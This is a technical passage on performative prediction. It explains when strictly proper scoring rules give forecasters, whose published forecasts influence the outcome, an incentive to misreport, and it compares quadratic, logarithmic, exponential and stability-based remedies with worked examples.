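No strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem entirely. For any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function whose only fixed point is p*, but under which some other report has a higher expected score. The influence bound L is below 1, so misreporting can occur even when the event's probability always changes by less than the forecast does.

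Their proof starts from a forecaster with complete control, for whom f(p) = p. Whatever she reports comes true, so every report is honest and has an expected score of G(p). A strictly convex curve can't reach its highest value strictly between its ends, so some other report p′ scores more than p*. Now weaken her control a little, so that the event moves only a share a of the way from p* to her forecast:

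f(p) = p* + a(p − p*)

The only fixed point is now p*, and L equals a. A report of p* scores exactly what it did before. A report of p′ is slightly inaccurate and scores a little less than before, but the difference approaches zero as a approaches 1, so p′ still scores better than p* when a is close enough to 1. For example, let p* be 0.5 and a be 0.9 under the quadratic rule. A report of 0.9 leads to a true chance of 0.86 and an expected squared error of 0.122, about half the honest report's 0.25.

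A forecaster can usually gain by misreporting with far less than nearly complete control over the outcome. By the optimum condition, an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if her influence or her stake is zero at that report. If her only honest report is 0.7, her stake there is not zero under the quadratic rule, so any influence at 0.7, however small, gives her a reason to misreport.

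### Honesty as a coincidence

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that honest reports are rarely the best ones. If the response function is drawn at random from some collection of smooth curves, then with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. The theorem requires curves whose slope changes smoothly and a distribution that spreads its probability out, so that no exact combination of height and slope at a point has a positive chance. Their example is a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing smooth random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

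The proof starts from the same requirement, that the influence or the stake be zero. If the stake is zero, the report is at the minimum of the honest-score curve, and a strictly convex curve has at most one minimum. For the usual rules that minimum is at 0.5, so f would have to equal 0.5 at p = 0.5, which has probability zero for a random curve.

If instead the influence is zero, f must be flat where it crosses the diagonal, so the single number p has to satisfy two equations, f(p) = p and f′(p) = 0. A smooth random curve will certainly cross the diagonal and may well have flat points, but the probability that it is flat at a crossing is zero. With n outcomes, the influence has to be zero in at least one direction, and a similar count gives 2n − 2 equations in 2n − 3 unknowns.

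This result applies to real forecasts only to the extent that real response functions resemble random smooth curves. Some clearly don't. The response function for rain is flat everywhere, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. People may also ignore forecasts over a whole range. Suppose an outbreak has a chance of 0.3, and a health ministry acts to reduce that chance only if the forecast exceeds 0.5. The response function is flat around 0.3, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting slightly more or less than that. She also gains nothing by prompting the ministry to act, because she would have to report more than 0.5 for an event with a chance of 0.3 or less. Under the quadratic rule, her best report is the honest one, 0.3. Thresholds like this are common in policy, and they make honest reporting more likely to be optimal than the theorem suggests.

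The theorem also leaves out reports of exactly 0 or 1, which can be honest or badly wrong. If a bank is so fragile that declaring a run certain would guarantee one, the declaration is true and its expected squared error is zero, the lowest possible. But the forecaster scored by the quadratic rule declares high inflation certain when its true chance is 0.81, a kind of error that the logarithmic rule prevents.

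### How far off the report can be

A best report that almost never equals the truth might still be close to it. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |g(p)| / g′(p)

We call this the accuracy bound. For reports strictly between 0 and 1, it follows from the optimum condition, in which the inaccuracy equals influence times stake divided by curvature. Replacing the influence at the report with L, the largest influence anywhere, gives the bound. A best report of exactly 1 need not meet the optimum condition, because the forecaster might want to go higher and can't. But lowering that report slightly can't help her, so the penalty for overstating can't exceed what she gains from her stake, and the bound still holds.

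With more than two outcomes, "stake" means the length of the slope vector, and "curvature" means the smallest curvature in any direction. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a small step from the best report straight towards the true probabilities. Per unit of step, the improvement in accuracy raises the expected score by at least the curvature times the squared inaccuracy, and the accompanying change in the event lowers it by at most the stake times L times the inaccuracy. The gain can't exceed the loss, because no step away from the best report can raise the expected score. Dividing both by the inaccuracy shows that the inaccuracy is at most the stake times L, divided by the curvature.

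The scoring rule enters the bound only through the ratio of stake to curvature. Multiplying the ratio by L gives the largest possible inaccuracy at each report:

| Report p | Stake/curvature, quadratic rule | Stake/curvature, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Under the quadratic rule the ratio is the distance between the report and one half, so the inaccuracy is at most 0.5L. Under the logarithmic rule the ratio peaks at about 0.224, for reports near 0.18 and 0.82, so the inaccuracy is at most about 0.224L. As a report approaches certainty the logarithmic stake grows without limit, but the curvature grows faster. If raising the forecast by ten points can move the event by one point, a quadratic-rule forecaster may be off by 5 points and a logarithmic-rule forecaster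 by 2.2. (Oesterheld and colleagues measure straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. With two outcomes this is √2 times the error in probability, so their limit for the logarithmic rule is 0.316L.)

Errors under the logarithmic rule can look small in percentage points when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, with a linear response function that has slope 0.5 and a fixed point of 0.9445, the best report under the logarithmic rule is 0.99, and the true chance is then about 0.967. The error is only 2.3 points, but a reader who prepares for a 1 percent risk of failure faces a 3.3 percent risk. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also measured errors in log odds, which reflect such ratios, and found that these errors remain large when the fixed point is close to 0 or 1.

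The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it assumes the greatest influence whatever the report is. In the election example L is 1.2, so before the forecast arrives the quadratic rule guarantees only that the error is at most 60 points. Once the forecaster has reported 0.681, a reader who knows L can use the report's distance from one half to lower the limit to 22 points. The actual error is 8 points, because the influence at 0.681 is only 0.43. Both calculations require a value for L, and the person asking doesn't know f, so she would have to estimate how strongly people could react to forecasts that nobody has published yet.

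### Accurate forecasts far from the fixed point

Inaccuracy doesn't measure how far the forecaster has strayed from what an honest forecaster would have said. When L is below 1 there is a single fixed point p*, and Oesterheld and colleagues bound the distance to it by dividing the accuracy bound by 1 − L:

|p − p*| ≤ L/(1 − L) × |g(p)| / g′(p)

The distance from the report p to the fixed point p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. The first of these is the inaccuracy. Since p* equals f(p*), the second is the distance between two values of f, which is at most L times the distance from p to p*. The distance from p to p* is therefore at most the inaccuracy plus L times itself, which means it is at most the inaccuracy multiplied by 1/(1 − L).

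The inflation forecaster, whose influence is 0.3, reports a number as far from the fixed point as her error allows. She reports 0.85 when the true chance is 0.745, an error of 10.5 points. Dividing that error by 1 − 0.3 gives 15 points, the distance between her report and the fixed point of 0.7. The election forecaster's reports push the chance the other way, so the true chance and the report lie on opposite sides of the fixed point. That report is 8 points from the true chance but only 5 points from the fixed point.

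In percentage points, the two bounds allow the following errors at most:

| L | Inaccuracy, quadratic | Inaccuracy, logarithmic | Distance to fixed point, quadratic | Distance to fixed point, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11.2 | 50 | 22.4 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 16.8 | no limit | 67.2 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 20.1 | no limit | no limit |

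"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100 points, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. This happens once L exceeds two thirds under the quadratic rule and about 0.82 under the logarithmic rule.

A cleverer proof wouldn't rescue the distance bound near L = 1. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct response functions with L below 1 where the best report is almost 100 points from the fixed point. One of their curves would suit a charity appeal whose donors give only if they expect it to succeed. Any forecast of 0.8 or more leaves the chance of success at 0.8. A lower forecast drags the chance down almost as far as itself:

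f(p) = 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − p)

The only fixed point is 0.8, and reporting it gives an expected squared error of 0.16. But if the forecaster reports that the appeal has no chance, donors stay away and the chance falls to 0.024. Her expected squared error is then also 0.024, the lowest of any report. Her report is 2.4 percentage points below the true chance and 80 points below the honest forecast, which would probably have let the appeal succeed. The result is similar under the logarithmic rule, where the best report is about 0.005 and the true chance is then 0.028.

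This works because L is so close to 1. Every forecast below 0.8 misses the truth by only 3 percent of its distance from 0.8, so the forecaster can report a number far from 0.8, lose little accuracy, and still get the full gain in predictability. A similar example can be built for any strictly proper rule, because a strictly convex curve is higher near at least one of its ends than anywhere in the middle, and the response function only has to stay close to the diagonal towards that end. If the person asking knows nothing about f except that L is below 1, no strictly proper rule can guarantee her anything about how far the forecast will be from the fixed point. If she knows that L is at most 0.9, for example, and there are only two outcomes, she can choose a rule built for that limit.

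### Errors in simulated forecasts

A bound describes the worst case. To see what typical errors might look like, Oesterheld and colleagues computed best reports for many linear response functions. With two outcomes, they varied both the slope and the fixed point from 0 to 1. For each slope, they compared the largest errors with the two bounds.

For slopes up to 0.5, the bounds are tight under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, meaning that some fixed point produces the largest error the bound allows. Under the quadratic rule, the worst fixed point is one for which the best report only just reaches 1. With a slope of 0.2, that fixed point is 0.875. The forecaster reports 1 when the true chance is 0.9, so the error is 10 percentage points, or half the slope.

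When the slope is above 0.5, a forecaster scored with the quadratic rule always reports 0 or 1, and more influence brings the true probability closer to her report. The largest error falls from 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5 to 10 points at a slope of 0.8. The accuracy bound would allow an error of 40 points at that higher slope.

We can use the linear formula for the quadratic rule to calculate how often errors of a given size occur. If all slopes from 0 to 1 and all fixed points are equally likely, the best report is off by more than 5 points in 48 percent of cases and by more than 10 points in 23 percent. The average error is 6.25 points. But half of these forecasters have slopes above 0.5, which is a lot of influence for one published number. If slopes go no higher than 0.2, the average error is 2.5 points, about 15 percent of errors exceed 5 points, and none exceeds 10. The frequency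 of large errors therefore depends mostly on how much influence forecasters have, and Oesterheld and colleagues do not estimate that influence for real forecasts.

They also simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. For each run they drew five random lists of probabilities, one per outcome. Each list gives the chances that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain, and a less decisive forecast leads to a weighted average of the lists. They generated 1,000 response functions and abandoned 52 runs that hadn't finished within 120 seconds. The other 948 gave these results, in straight-line distance:

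| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An inaccuracy of 0.100 could mean that the forecaster overstates one outcome by 7 percentage points and understates another by 7. Leaving out the 52 abandoned runs can't have inflated the average much, because the mean would still be 0.095 if all of them had produced perfectly accurate reports.

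With five outcomes the accuracy bound is loose: it allows an inaccuracy of 0.894L, which exceeds the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average, about four times the size of a typical error. L measures how far the event moves in the direction in which it responds most. That is the only direction when there are two outcomes, but with five the forecaster's stake may lie in a direction in which she has little influence. A version of the bound that uses the actual report, L times the report's distance from an even forecast, exceeds the actual inaccuracy by only 0.064 on average, but a reader can apply it only after the forecaster has reported.

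Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even forecast (0.41) than with the amount of influence, L (0.31). This fits the two-outcome case, in which a forecaster who reports a probability near one half gets about the same score whichever outcome occurs.

The averages also depend on the kind of world that random lists produce. The trend lines that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results imply an average L of about 0.56, so these forecasters are very influential, which tends to make errors larger. The same trend lines imply that the average fixed point is only about 0.16 from an even forecast, compared with 0.89 for a certain outcome. The simulated events are therefore hard to predict even for an honest forecaster, and her stake near the fixed point is small, which tends to make errors smaller. The average of 0.100 combines both effects,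 so it is hard to apply to elections or bank runs.

Linear models also can't reproduce some of the worst behaviour. Apart from degenerate cases, a linear response function has only one fixed point, so a forecaster never has a choice between predicting calm and predicting a panic when either prediction would come true. Under the quadratic rule, the best report in the two-outcome linear models is never more than 50 points from the fixed point. But with the charity's response function, which has a single bend, it is 80 points away.

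The two-outcome simulations also leave out downward slopes, where a higher report makes the event less likely. Errors are smaller in these cases. With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.4, the quadratic-rule forecaster reports 1 when the true chance is 0.82, an error of 18 points. With a slope of −0.4, she reports 0.656 when the true chance is 0.718, an error of 6 points. When the slope is downward, she has to move her report towards one half to make the event more predictable, and her stake in the outcome shrinks as she does so. Misreporting may therefore be a smaller problem for predictions of traffic jams than for predictions of bank runs, even if people react to both equally strongly.

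### Forecasters who act on the event

In their lecture notes *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt distinguish between forecasts that change behaviour by informing people and prediction markets that give people a financial reason to act. As evidence that information matters, they cite a 2012 study by Anderson and Magruder, who found that an extra half star on the review site Yelp affects how often restaurants sell out. The study is evidence that published ratings influence outcomes, but it isn't evidence of misreporting.

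In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo study the incentive to act. They warn that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may encourage sabotage.

A scoring rule can give a forecaster a stake in the outcome. Suppose an employee reports a 0.1 chance that a product will launch on time, and her employer scores her with the quadratic rule. Her score will be 0.8 higher if the launch is late, so once she has reported, she gains by causing a delay. To remove this temptation, the employer needs a proper rule that never scores her higher for a late launch than for a punctual one. The quadratic rule with a one-point bonus for a punctual launch works because the expected score for an honest report, G(p) = p², never falls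 as the probability p of a punctual launch rises.

Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper rules that avoid rewarding harmful actions. They show that with n forecasters, an employer using such a rule must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as with a mechanism without this protection. A plausible reason is that any one forecaster could sabotage the launch, so each needs a separate stake in its success.

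Unlike a performative forecaster, the saboteur has no reason to misreport. She influences the chance of a punctual launch through her actions and chooses her report separately, so a strictly proper rule gives her the highest expected score for reporting exactly the chance she plans to bring about. A performative forecaster's report both describes the event and influences it, so her best report is a compromise between the two.

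In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) prove a version of this for people who forecast their own behaviour. In their example, a requester pays a worker to photograph a certain place tomorrow and asks her for the probability that she will do it in the daytime rather than at night. Her preference depends on the weather, which she doesn't know yet. They show that if the payment follows a strictly proper rule, her best declaration is self-fulfilling, meaning that the way she then prefers to act in each kind of weather matches the probabilities she declared. If the rule isn't strictly proper, there is at least one possible worker whose best declaration isn't self-fulfilling.

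The proof has two steps. First, if her declaration differed from her plan, she could keep the plan, declare its true probabilities and expect a higher payment. Second, if she would want to depart from the plan in some kind of weather, a plan that already included that departure would have been better from the start.

In their example, tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to her if it's sunny, 5 if it's cloudy and 0 if it rains, and working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. Without a payment, she has no preference between day and night when it's cloudy, and if she chose by tossing a coin, her chance of taking a daytime photograph would be 0.8. If the requester pays her by the spherical rule, with a maximum of 5, then declaring 0.8 would earn her 4.85 for a daytime photograph and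 1.21 for one at night, so she would prefer to work in the daytime when it's cloudy. Her best plan is to work in the daytime unless it rains, and to declare 0.9.

This forecast is honest, but the payment has made her more predictable. Oka and colleagues accept such distortions in exchange for reliable declarations and show that the resulting loss never exceeds the maximum payment. They tested their approach in computer simulations rather than with people. Finding the best plan can be very hard because the number of plans can grow exponentially, so they used a shortcut that improves a plan step by step. It gave simulated workers more than 92 percent of the best achievable value, and the resulting declarations were still self-fulfilling.

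In the photography example, if the requester raises the maximum payment above about 8.5, the worker does best to report that a daytime photograph is certain and to take it in the daytime even when it rains.

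## Choosing a scoring rule for two outcomes, and why it fails for three

Someone who asks for a forecast usually can't choose how people will respond to it, but she can choose the scoring rule. By the accuracy bound, the report with the highest expected score has an error of at most L times the ratio of stake to curvature. This ratio goes up to 0.5 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22 under the logarithmic rule. If she knows nothing about the response function except a value for L, she could look for a rule that keeps the ratio much lower. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for two outcomes she can make the guaranteed error as small as she likes, although the stakes then differ enormously from one forecast to another. No proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

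### An exponential rule

Making the honest-score curve sharply bent everywhere doesn't improve on the quadratic rule. The curvature g′(p) is the rate at which the stake g(p) changes. If the curvature is at least c everywhere, the stake rises by at least c between p = 0 and p = 1, so its size is at least c/2 at one end. The largest stake divided by the smallest curvature is therefore at least 0.5, and the quadratic rule achieves 0.5. To do better, a rule needs high curvature where the stake is large and can have low curvature elsewhere.

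An exponential function grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exactly what is needed. Oesterheld and colleagues use

g(p) = e^(Kp), with G(p) = e^(Kp)/K

The slope of g is K times g, so the ratio of stake to curvature is 1/K at every report. The best report is therefore off by at most L/K. G is strictly convex, so the rule is strictly proper. The score is e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

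Suppose L is 0.5 and the person asking wants the forecast to be within one percentage point of the truth. She needs 0.5/K = 0.01, so K = 50. In general, K is L divided by the error she will tolerate. The published proof by Oesterheld and colleagues uses a K half as large, which only guarantees that the error is at most twice what she intended. An earlier post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022), gives the correct value.

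For the inflation forecaster with an influence of 0.3, the optimum condition under the exponential rule with K = 50 becomes p − f(p) = 0.3/50. She reports 0.709 when the true chance is 0.703, an error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 under the quadratic rule.

The person asking doesn't need an exact value for L. If she chooses K = 50 assuming L is 0.5 and the true L is 1, the error is at most two points instead of one. The guarantee fails only if the response function jumps, because then no finite L describes it.

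Keeping the report close to the fixed point requires a larger K. The distance bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − L), so K has to be L/(1 − L) divided by the target distance. For L = 0.5 and a target distance of one percentage point (0.01), K is 100. In the charity example, where L is 0.97, the same target requires a K of about 3,200. The required K grows without limit as L approaches 1.

With a smaller K, the forecaster's best report can still be accurate but far from the honest forecast. Suppose the person asking applies the exponential rule with K = 50 to the chance that the appeal fails. The forecaster's best report then implies a 0.153 chance of success, and the true chance becomes 0.173. Her report is within two percentage points of the true chance but 65 below the honest forecast of 0.8. If the rule applies to the chance of success instead, she gains from a higher chance of success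 and reports exactly 0.8.

### The price of accuracy

Under the exponential rule, the forecaster's loss from a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true chance. With K = 50, the loss is e^25 (about 7 × 10¹⁰) times as large at q = 0.75 as at q = 0.25. If overstating a chance of 0.25 by one percentage point costs her a cent, the same mistake at 0.75 costs her about $720 million.

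A milder rule gives the same guarantee. The proof uses a stake that grows in one direction only, but the stake can also grow outwards from the middle:

g(p) = e^(K(p − 0.5)) − e^(−K(p − 0.5))

Its slope is K times the sum of the two exponentials, and the sum of two positive numbers is always larger than their difference. The ratio of stake to curvature is therefore still below 1/K. This two-sided rule treats the two outcomes alike, and its stakes vary much less. The next table compares the most and the least expensive places to make a very small misreport, for true chances between 0.25 and 0.75:

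| K | Largest error if L = 0.5 | Largest error if L = 0.1 | Cost ratio, one-sided rule | Cost ratio, two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 1 point | 148 | 6 |
| 25 | 2 points | 0.4 points | 270,000 | 260 |
| 50 | 1 point | 0.2 points | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 130,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

The first row looks usable. When a forecast has little influence (L = 0.1), a two-sided rule with K = 10 guarantees an error of at most one point, compared with 2.2 points under the logarithmic rule and 5 under the quadratic. It penalizes mistakes at 0.75 about six times as heavily as mistakes at 0.5. Two-sided rules become less usable when forecasts have a lot of influence or the person asking wants great precision.

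*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) requires every payment to lie between fixed limits. The upper limit caps what the person asking could owe, and the lower one means the forecaster never has to pay. If the person asking shifts and scales the one-sided rule with K = 50 so that all payments lie between zero and $1 million, most forecasters still have no practical reason to be careful. A forecaster who believes 0.98 and reports 0.99 loses about $1,300 in expectation, but one who believes 0.75 and reports 0.76 loses about a cent, and the same error at 0.25 loses less than a trillionth of a dollar.

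Risk aversion matters when payments are larger, and proper rules don't account for it. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and is paid by a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. If she reports 0.75, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which she expects to average 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 either way, and she will prefer to do so if she dislikes risk enough.

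Liu and Saona model risk aversion with exponential utility, in which a parameter θ measures how much a person dislikes risk. For a differentiable strictly proper rule, working out the best report in that model gives a simple formula when the forecast has no influence:

log odds of the report = log odds of the belief − θ × stake

Under the exponential rule, the correction is negligible for low forecasts and very large for high ones. Suppose K = 50, the stake is $1,000 at a report of 0.75, and the forecaster would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses her $100. If she believes the chance is 0.9, she reports about 0.752. If she believes it is 0.99, she reports about 0.774, because an honest report would put $163 million at risk. A rule meant to remove errors of a few points has therefore introduced one of more than 20. Liu and Saona also work out which rules lead such people to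 report honestly, but the designer has to know θ.

The same imbalance affects what an AI model learns in training, even though no money is involved. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with this rule may predict probabilities near one half much worse than those near two thirds, because accuracy matters exponentially more at two thirds. Treutlein and colleagues add that numerical problems could make the objective hard to train on. For example, the common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, so when a computer adds a training signal from a question at 0.25 to one 7 × 10¹⁰ times as large, rounding erases the smaller signal.

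### Why every such rule has uneven stakes

The two-sided rule reduces the imbalance, but no rule can remove it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a proper rule guarantees an error below ε for every response function with influence bound L, the penalty for a misreport of a given size must vary across the range by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

Their proof takes any probability p₀ and an event whose chance falls by L points for each point added to the forecast near p₀. The only honest forecast is p₀. A report d points away is wrong by (1 + L)d points, because the chance moves Ld points in the opposite direction. A rule that guarantees an error of at most ε must therefore keep the best report within ε/(1 + L) of p₀.

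Suppose the forecaster's stake there is positive. Lowering her report a little makes the event more likely, and her gain is proportional to her stake. Only the penalty for inaccuracy can offset this gain, and it depends on how much the stake changes between the two reports. So the stake must change by at least a certain fraction of its size over a short interval. Since p₀ could be almost anywhere, the same requirement holds all along the range, and the growth compounds. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the stake must grow by at least two sevenths for every 2.7-point rise in the report. Where the stake is negative, it must grow in size in the same way as the report falls.

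The theorem's explicit formula gives a weak bound for moderate targets. For L = 0.5, an error of 0.01 and chances between 0.25 and 0.75, it requires the largest penalty for misreporting to be at least 0.4 times the smallest, which is true of any rule. For an error of 0.001, the required factor is about 6 × 10⁸. The two-sided rule has a factor of around 10⁵⁴ at that target, so there may be much milder rules that nobody has found. But even at the theorem's minimum, if the smallest penalty were one cent, the largest would be about $6 million.

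### Honest about which fixed point?

A larger K brings the report closer to a true forecast, but it doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between several true forecasts. Under the one-sided rule she always prefers the highest fixed point, because G is increasing on [0, 1].

The bank run has an L of about 1.25, so K = 125 guarantees an error of at most one percentage point. The forecaster then reports a 0.913 chance of a run, and the true chance is 0.908. This report is far more accurate than the one the forecaster makes under the quadratic rule, that a run is certain, but it is just as bad for the bank.

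The person asking can reverse the preference by applying the same rule to the chance of no run. The best report then puts the chance of a run at 0.095, close to the true chance of 0.098. By contrast, the calm forecast under the quadratic rule with a penalty for runs understated the risk by a factor of four. So for two outcomes, an exponential rule can produce a nearly honest report at the better end of the range, provided the person asking knows which end she wants.

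### A third outcome

Suppose an election has three possible results: A wins, B wins, or neither wins outright. If the forecast gives A and B equal chances, each wins with probability 0.45, and the chance of no outright winner is 0.1. If the forecast shows either candidate in the lead, some voters abandon minor parties, and the chance of no outright winner falls by two points for every ten points of lead, until it reaches zero at a lead of 50 points. A and B gain equally from this, so their true chances stay equal whatever lead the forecast shows. The only honest forecast is therefore 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for no outright winner.

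Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster reports a chance of 0.545 for one candidate and 0.386 for the other, although each has a true chance of 0.466. The rule doesn't determine which candidate she favours. She reports the chance of no winner correctly, at 0.068. Publishing the false 16-point lead makes the least likely result even less likely, so the election becomes more predictable.

The logarithmic rule, which gave the better guarantee with two outcomes, does much worse here. The best report gives one candidate a chance of 0.75, the other 0.25, and no outright winner zero. Once this report is made, the two candidates actually have equal chances. The response function has an L of about 0.35 in straight-line distance, and the quadratic rule would not allow an error this large for any response function with that L. For three outcomes, the general accuracy bound gives no finite limit for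 the logarithmic rule, because when one outcome is very unlikely, the incentive to avoid it is large but the curvature between the two likely outcomes stays near 2.

With two outcomes, every report lies on a line, and changing the report always means moving up or down the honest-score curve. With three, the possible reports fill a triangle, with certainty of each outcome at a corner and the even forecast in the centre. The honest-score curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface over this triangle, and the forecaster can now also move sideways along its contours, the lines on which G is constant. Honest reports anywhere on a contour score the same. The stake is an arrow that points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. In the election example, the forecaster moves her report along the contour, from a level race to a false lead, and the true probabilities move uphill in response.

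Making the bowl steeper can't stop her from misreporting. Replacing G with an exponential of G steepens the bowl but leaves its contours where they were, and it increases the reward for moving uphill and the penalty for a small sideways misreport by the same factor. The balance between them depends on how sharply the contour bends. The more sharply it bends, the faster the uphill direction changes as she moves along it, and the larger the penalty is relative to the reward. A designer could choose a rule whose contours bend sharply at one place, but each contour has to go around the middle of the triangle, so it can't bend sharply everywhere.

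### The proof for three outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a proof for every proper rule. They draw a circle centred on the even forecast, with a radius half the distance from there to the sides of the triangle. Let P be the point on the circle where G is highest. The contour through P encloses the circle and touches it at P. Because the contour never enters the circle, a short stretch of it starting at P can turn only by a small angle.

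Let Q be the far end of that stretch. We build the response function around P and Q, much like the one in the election. Its honest forecast lies just below P. If the report moves sideways in either direction, the true probabilities move straight uphill by L times that distance, where L is small. They stop moving once the report reaches Q.

An accurate report can't have slid far, because sliding makes it inaccurate. If its error is at most half the sideways distance to Q, the resulting probabilities are no higher than P, so its expected score is at most G(P).

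A forecaster who reports Q does better. Q lies on the same contour as P, so G has the same value at both. But reporting Q puts the true probabilities uphill of P, and the uphill direction at Q is almost the same as at P. The tangent plane at Q determines her expected score, and at the true probabilities this plane is higher than the value of G on the contour. So Q has a higher expected score than every accurate report, although its error is at least twice the error allowed.

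For small L, this argument shows that no proper rule can guarantee an error below about 0.013L, measured as a straight-line distance in the triangle. When L = 0.1, that is 0.0013, or about a tenth of a percentage point on each of two outcomes. The best guarantee that Oesterheld and colleagues give for three outcomes is the quadratic rule's, about 0.82L, which is 64 times as high. Another proper rule might therefore do much better than the quadratic rule, though its guaranteed error would still have to grow in proportion to L.

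The room for improvement is probably smaller than a factor of 64. For a smooth rule, the optimum condition at a single point gives a sideways error of at least L times the radius of the circle that best fits the contour there. The starting circle in the proof could be almost as large as the triangle allows, with a radius of about 0.41, and the contour that touches it is at least as flat as the circle at that point. This suggests a minimum error of around 0.4L, half the quadratic rule's limit. It isn't a proof, because the calculation covers only nearby reports, and a very different one might score higher.

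### Splitting the question

The theorem still applies if we ask one forecaster a yes/no question about each outcome and pay for each answer by an exponential rule, provided her answers add up to 1. This is because the sum of her payments is itself a proper rule for the whole list of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows directly from their result.

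In the election example, the split rule with K = 50 for each question shrinks the false lead from 16 points to less than one. But it fails under a different response function. Suppose three candidates A, B and C have chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if the forecast shows B and C level. For every ten points by which the forecast separates B and C, A's chance rises by two points, while the true chances of B and C stay equal. The forecaster's best report is then about 0.66 for A, 0.34 for B and zero for C, although the true chances are about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

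Her answer about A is accurate to within half a point, but her answers about B and C are each off by 17 points, compared with about 9 under the quadratic rule. The exponential rule gives her such a large stake in A, relative to B and C, that she misreports both of the others to make A slightly more likely.

Scoring only one question, picked at random after she has answered, wouldn't change her incentives, because her expected payment would be the average over the questions. Asking the questions in sequence wouldn't help either. If the first question is whether A will win and the second is who will win if A doesn't, her two answers determine a complete list of probabilities, and the combined payment is still a proper scoring rule for that list.

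Splitting the work between separate forecasters looks more promising. Suppose three people each forecast a different one of A, B and C, and each is paid only for her own forecast. If the others' forecasts stay fixed, each person faces a question with two outcomes, so the two-outcome guarantee applies to her. When none of them can gain by changing her forecast alone, each is off by at most L/K, where L now limits how far her forecast can move the chance of her own outcome. In the last example, the person forecasting A would like a gap between B and C, but she cannot report one.

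This argument is an incomplete inference from the two-outcome theorem. It assumes that the forecasters settle on such a set of answers, which may not exist for every response function, and that they don't cooperate. If they agree to share their pay, they have the incentives of a single forecaster again, and the person forecasting A can pay her colleagues to invent the gap. Their answers also may not add up to exactly 1, although the total will be close if all three errors are small.

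Someone who needs only one probability can avoid the problem by asking only for that one. A forecaster who states only the chance that A wins can't misreport by shifting probability between B and C. This solution doesn't extend to conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues later proved a separate impossibility result for those forecasts.

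## Training objectives that treat the outcome as fixed

Another remedy keeps an ordinary scoring rule, such as the quadratic or the logarithmic, and changes what the forecaster maximises, whereas an exponential scoring rule changes only the formula that scores her. She picks the report that scores best against the event's current chance and treats that chance as fixed, even though publishing the report will change it. If she repeats this until her report stops changing, the final report is honest. Ordinary machine learning often works this way already.

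### Stable forecasts

The idea comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction as a topic in machine learning. They call a model stable if no other model would do better on the data that the model itself brings about. Applied to forecasts, p* is stable if

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every report p

whereas p* is a score-maximising forecast if

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p)) for every report p

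The two conditions differ only in the last term. We score every alternative against the chance that p* produces when testing whether p* is stable, and against the chance that the alternative itself would produce when testing whether p* maximises the score.

Treutlein and Hudson, in a post that became an appendix to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, prove that under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A forecast p* is stable if it is a best report when the event's chance is held at f(p*). Because the rule is strictly proper, the only best report against a fixed chance is that chance itself, so p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*).

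The proof requires the rule to be strictly proper. If a rule instead awards one point whenever the outcome reported as more likely occurs, a report of 0.95 is stable even for an event whose chance is 0.7 regardless of the report.

The proof holds for any number of outcomes, so the impossibility result for three or more outcomes doesn't apply to this remedy. In the three-way election, the honest forecast is the only stable one under the quadratic rule.

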